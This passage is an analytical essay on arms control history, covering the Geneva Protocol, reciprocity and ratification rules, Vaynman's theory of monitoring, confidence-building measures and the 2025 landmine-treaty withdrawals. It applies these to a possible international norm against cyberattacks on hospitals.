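The Geneva Protocol let states keep making and storing gas. In 1920, military officers advising the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had argued that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani thought it would be even harder to stop states from making gas than from making guns. Many of the chemicals had commercial uses, much as hacking tools have defensive ones.

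Robert Cecil, one of the architects of the League of Nations, suggested ending the secrecy around research on war gases. If scientists published all of it, he argued, no country could expect to gain much from using the gases. A similar policy for software would have governments report every flaw they found to the supplier. This would work better than it could have with gas, because fixing a flaw can make a cyber weapon useless. But that would also make governments less willing to do it.

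Allowing states to possess the weapons removes the need for inspections and gives a victim something to retaliate with if a rival breaks its promise. But it also lets a state that plans to cheat prepare openly and strike with its whole arsenal. States took decades to prohibit possession as well, which they did in the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to break these bans, whatever an enemy does. Zanders notes that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, which would have contradicted this commitment.

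A promise to spare hospitals limits how states use cyber weapons, and the experts interviewed by Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter recommended rules of this kind. But a state could harm hospitals through carelessness as easily as on purpose. In May 2017 the WannaCry program, which spread through the leaked EternalBlue tool, disrupted hospitals across England. It seems to have infected whatever computers it could reach, so a promise not to target hospitals would not have covered it. States would also have to promise not to release programs that spread out of control, and an outsider could judge whether they had been careful enough only after the damage.

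### Waiting for named states to join

Some treaties protect a cautious state by binding nobody until particular countries have joined. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that banned gas in almost the same words as the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Bunn, in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, traces the wording to an American proposal. All five powers had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. France refused because it disliked the rules on submarines, so the ban on gas never came into force.

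The Protocol bound each country only once it had ratified, and only towards others that had also ratified. France ratified first, in 1926, so it initially had no obligations to anyone. By the time Britain ratified in 1930, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were all bound. A government could therefore wait for the rivals that worried it to ratify without blocking the agreement for the rest.

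Requiring a rival to join first removes only one of the three risks of non-reciprocity. In the earlier example, the rival was 90 percent likely to take each step, so once it has joined, the chance that it complies and stays is 81 percent. That is still too low for a state that values restraint alone at −4 and so needs to be 86 percent confident. But if the agreement also lapses if the rival breaches it, and the freedom to respond raises the value of restraint alone from −4 to −1, the state needs only 75 percent confidence and can accept. Two modest safeguards may therefore make a limit acceptable when neither would be enough by itself.

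If an agreement to spare hospitals needed ratification by certain countries, the obvious ones to name would be the United States, Russia and China. Each could then hold up the agreement over something else, as France did over submarines. Russia, for example, might ask for rules on information in return. Governments could also claim that they had no duty to spare hospitals until all three had ratified, which would weaken the voluntary norm they already accept.

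### When do rivals choose light or intrusive monitoring?

Rivals also have to decide how closely to watch each other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Some allow intrusive inspections, while others rely on states to report on themselves. Vaynman argues that the choice depends on what rivals previously expected of each other and on what has made them less certain.

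Uncertainty about whether a rival will comply can lead states to an agreement in two ways, which Vaynman calls "hedging" and "risking". States that confidently expect each other to comply can often manage without a formal agreement, but if they become less sure, they may hedge by writing down the terms and exchanging some information. When states confidently expect cheating, they sign nothing. If they become less sure of that, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

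The payoffs below are invented to show how this can work. Closer monitoring lowers the state's payoff when the rival is honest but limits the harm when the rival cheats.

| Arrangement | Rival complies | Rival cheats | Best when the chance of compliance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 2 | Below 33% |
| Intrusive monitoring | 3 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| Light monitoring | 3.75 | 0 | 67% to 80% |
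| Informal understanding | 4 | −1 | Above 80% |

If a state's confidence that its rival will comply falls from 90 to 75 percent, it should replace its informal understanding with a lightly monitored agreement. If its confidence rises from 10 to 40 percent, it should accept a closely monitored agreement, even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

Vaynman considers domestic politics an important source of doubt about how a rival will behave. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can make observers less sure that a country will act as it did before, even if they can't tell whether it will act better. In late 1986, advisers to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987, American officials met with Reagan and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.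 Three months later, the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which included intrusive inspections.

Vaynman claims only that political change makes agreements more likely on average. The United States changed presidents in 2025, but New START still expired without a replacement the next year. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending it.

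The theory implies that a limit on possessing cyber weapons is unlikely. Washington, Moscow and Beijing expect one another to cheat, so such a limit would require intrusive inspections, and inspecting cyber weapons can reveal enough to make them useless. A limit on attacking hospitals may be easier. If the three governments already expect one another to leave hospitals alone in peacetime, they could hedge with a written promise and regular reports on incidents. This would fail once they seriously suspected one another, because no government would believe a report from a rival it suspected.

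### Confidence-building measures

States that cannot agree on any limit may still agree to notify each other of military activity. *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) uses the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as its model. The Act asked its 35 signatories to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres near a border by more than 25,000 troops, and provided for foreign observers. By 2011 the standard was 42 days' notice for 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. A neighbour that saw unannounced troops near the border would have early warning that something was wrong.

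Observers at a realistic cyber attack exercise could learn how to defeat the weapons used in it, or discover weaknesses in the host's network. Borghard and Lonergan therefore think notification and observation will not work between cyber rivals, though allies can use them. They recommend five other measures. The right-hand column lists a possible application of each to hospitals.

| Borghard and Lonergan's proposal | A version for hospitals |
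|---|---|
| Experts from rival and allied countries agree on basic terms | A shared definition of a hospital's systems, including those its suppliers run |
| Private companies take part in exchanges of information | Medical software companies share what they know about attacks |
| Armed forces hold the offensive capabilities, and political leaders control their launch | No attacks on hospitals by gangs or contractors working for a state |
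| States agree on who may approve which operations | Each government says who could approve an operation that might affect a hospital |
| States do not compromise a supply chain indiscriminately | No hidden access to software that thousands of hospitals use |

The first two require little of a rival. The third requires a government to give up proxies, which let it deny its operations, and the United States has since moved the other way by allowing vetted private companies to carry out operations against criminals. The last one is almost an arms limit. Borghard and Lonergan expected capable states to keep compromising suppliers and hoped only to discourage them from doing so on a mass scale. Two years later, investigators discovered the SolarWinds hack, a supplier compromise on that scale.

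Hotlines have a mixed record. In autumn 2016 President Obama used a hotline meant to prevent accidental escalation to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russian hackers got into a small number of state election systems, but it is not known whether this was before or after the warning. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could at least help one government explain an accident to the other. A similar line for incidents at hospitals could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would not protect a hospital from an attack that a government had ordered and was willing to lie about.

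### Restraint that asks nothing of the rival

A state may also give up a weapon because it has little use for it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, before any treaty required the United States to give them up. The next year the State Department recommended joining the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, but not biological ones. The United States had no better reason to trust Soviet promises about biological weapons than about chemical ones. But biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union later built a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, yet the United States did not resume its own.

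Some states have accepted a limit that their rival did not, and later decided to withdraw. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Poland in 2012, according to Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*. Finland also joined in 2012. All five border Russia and announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty.

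On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban treaty. They cited increased threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025) and wanted to give their troops "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Arise News, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Treaty, Citing Russian Threat*). Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that Finland also intended to withdraw, and Reuters reported the formal notice in July (*Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025).

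Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention takes effect six months after a state gives notice. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and the mine-clearance charity MAG expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania planned to start official talks on buying or making mines after leaving, according to BNS's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

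Russia was outside the treaty both when these countries joined and when they left, so its refusal to join cannot explain the timing. They must have thought at first that restraint was worthwhile even if Russia kept its mines. Invasion seemed unlikely, mines maim civilians long after a war, and membership brought these countries into line with most of Europe. The Baltic states also joined at about the time they entered NATO, whose protection may have made mines seem less necessary, though this cannot be the whole explanation, since Finland gave up mines eleven years before it joined NATO and decided to take them back two years after.

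Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it seem more dangerous to go without landmines. Even if Russia had promised to give up its own, these five countries might still have left the treaty, because they want mines to slow an invading army, whatever weapons it carries.

The treaty's rules also encouraged them to leave early. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. A reservation like Britain's in 1930 would have released a country as soon as the enemy used mines, but the treaty allows no reservations. The treaty also bans stockpiles, so a country released this way would have had no mines to lay.

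Critics accept that the danger from Russia is real but dispute that leaving the Mine Ban Treaty is the right response. MAG acknowledged the neighbours' "legitimate fears" but objected to the indiscriminate harm that mines cause. Human Rights Watch argued in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that withdrawal would needlessly put civilians at long-term risk, and 101 Nobel laureates appealed in support of the treaty. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, saw the announcements as eroding the international norm. The danger to civilians is well established, but the five governments evidently consider invasion the greater risk. The effect on the norm will depend on whether any of the more than 150 remaining members also leave.

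A government could promise not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, whatever its rivals did. It would give up little, because disabling a hospital seldom brings much military advantage and usually loses the attacker sympathy abroad. But the promise would protect only other countries' patients, so the government would still have to defend its own hospitals. It might also reconsider in a war for survival, particularly if an enemy's military hospital shared a network with a neighboring base.
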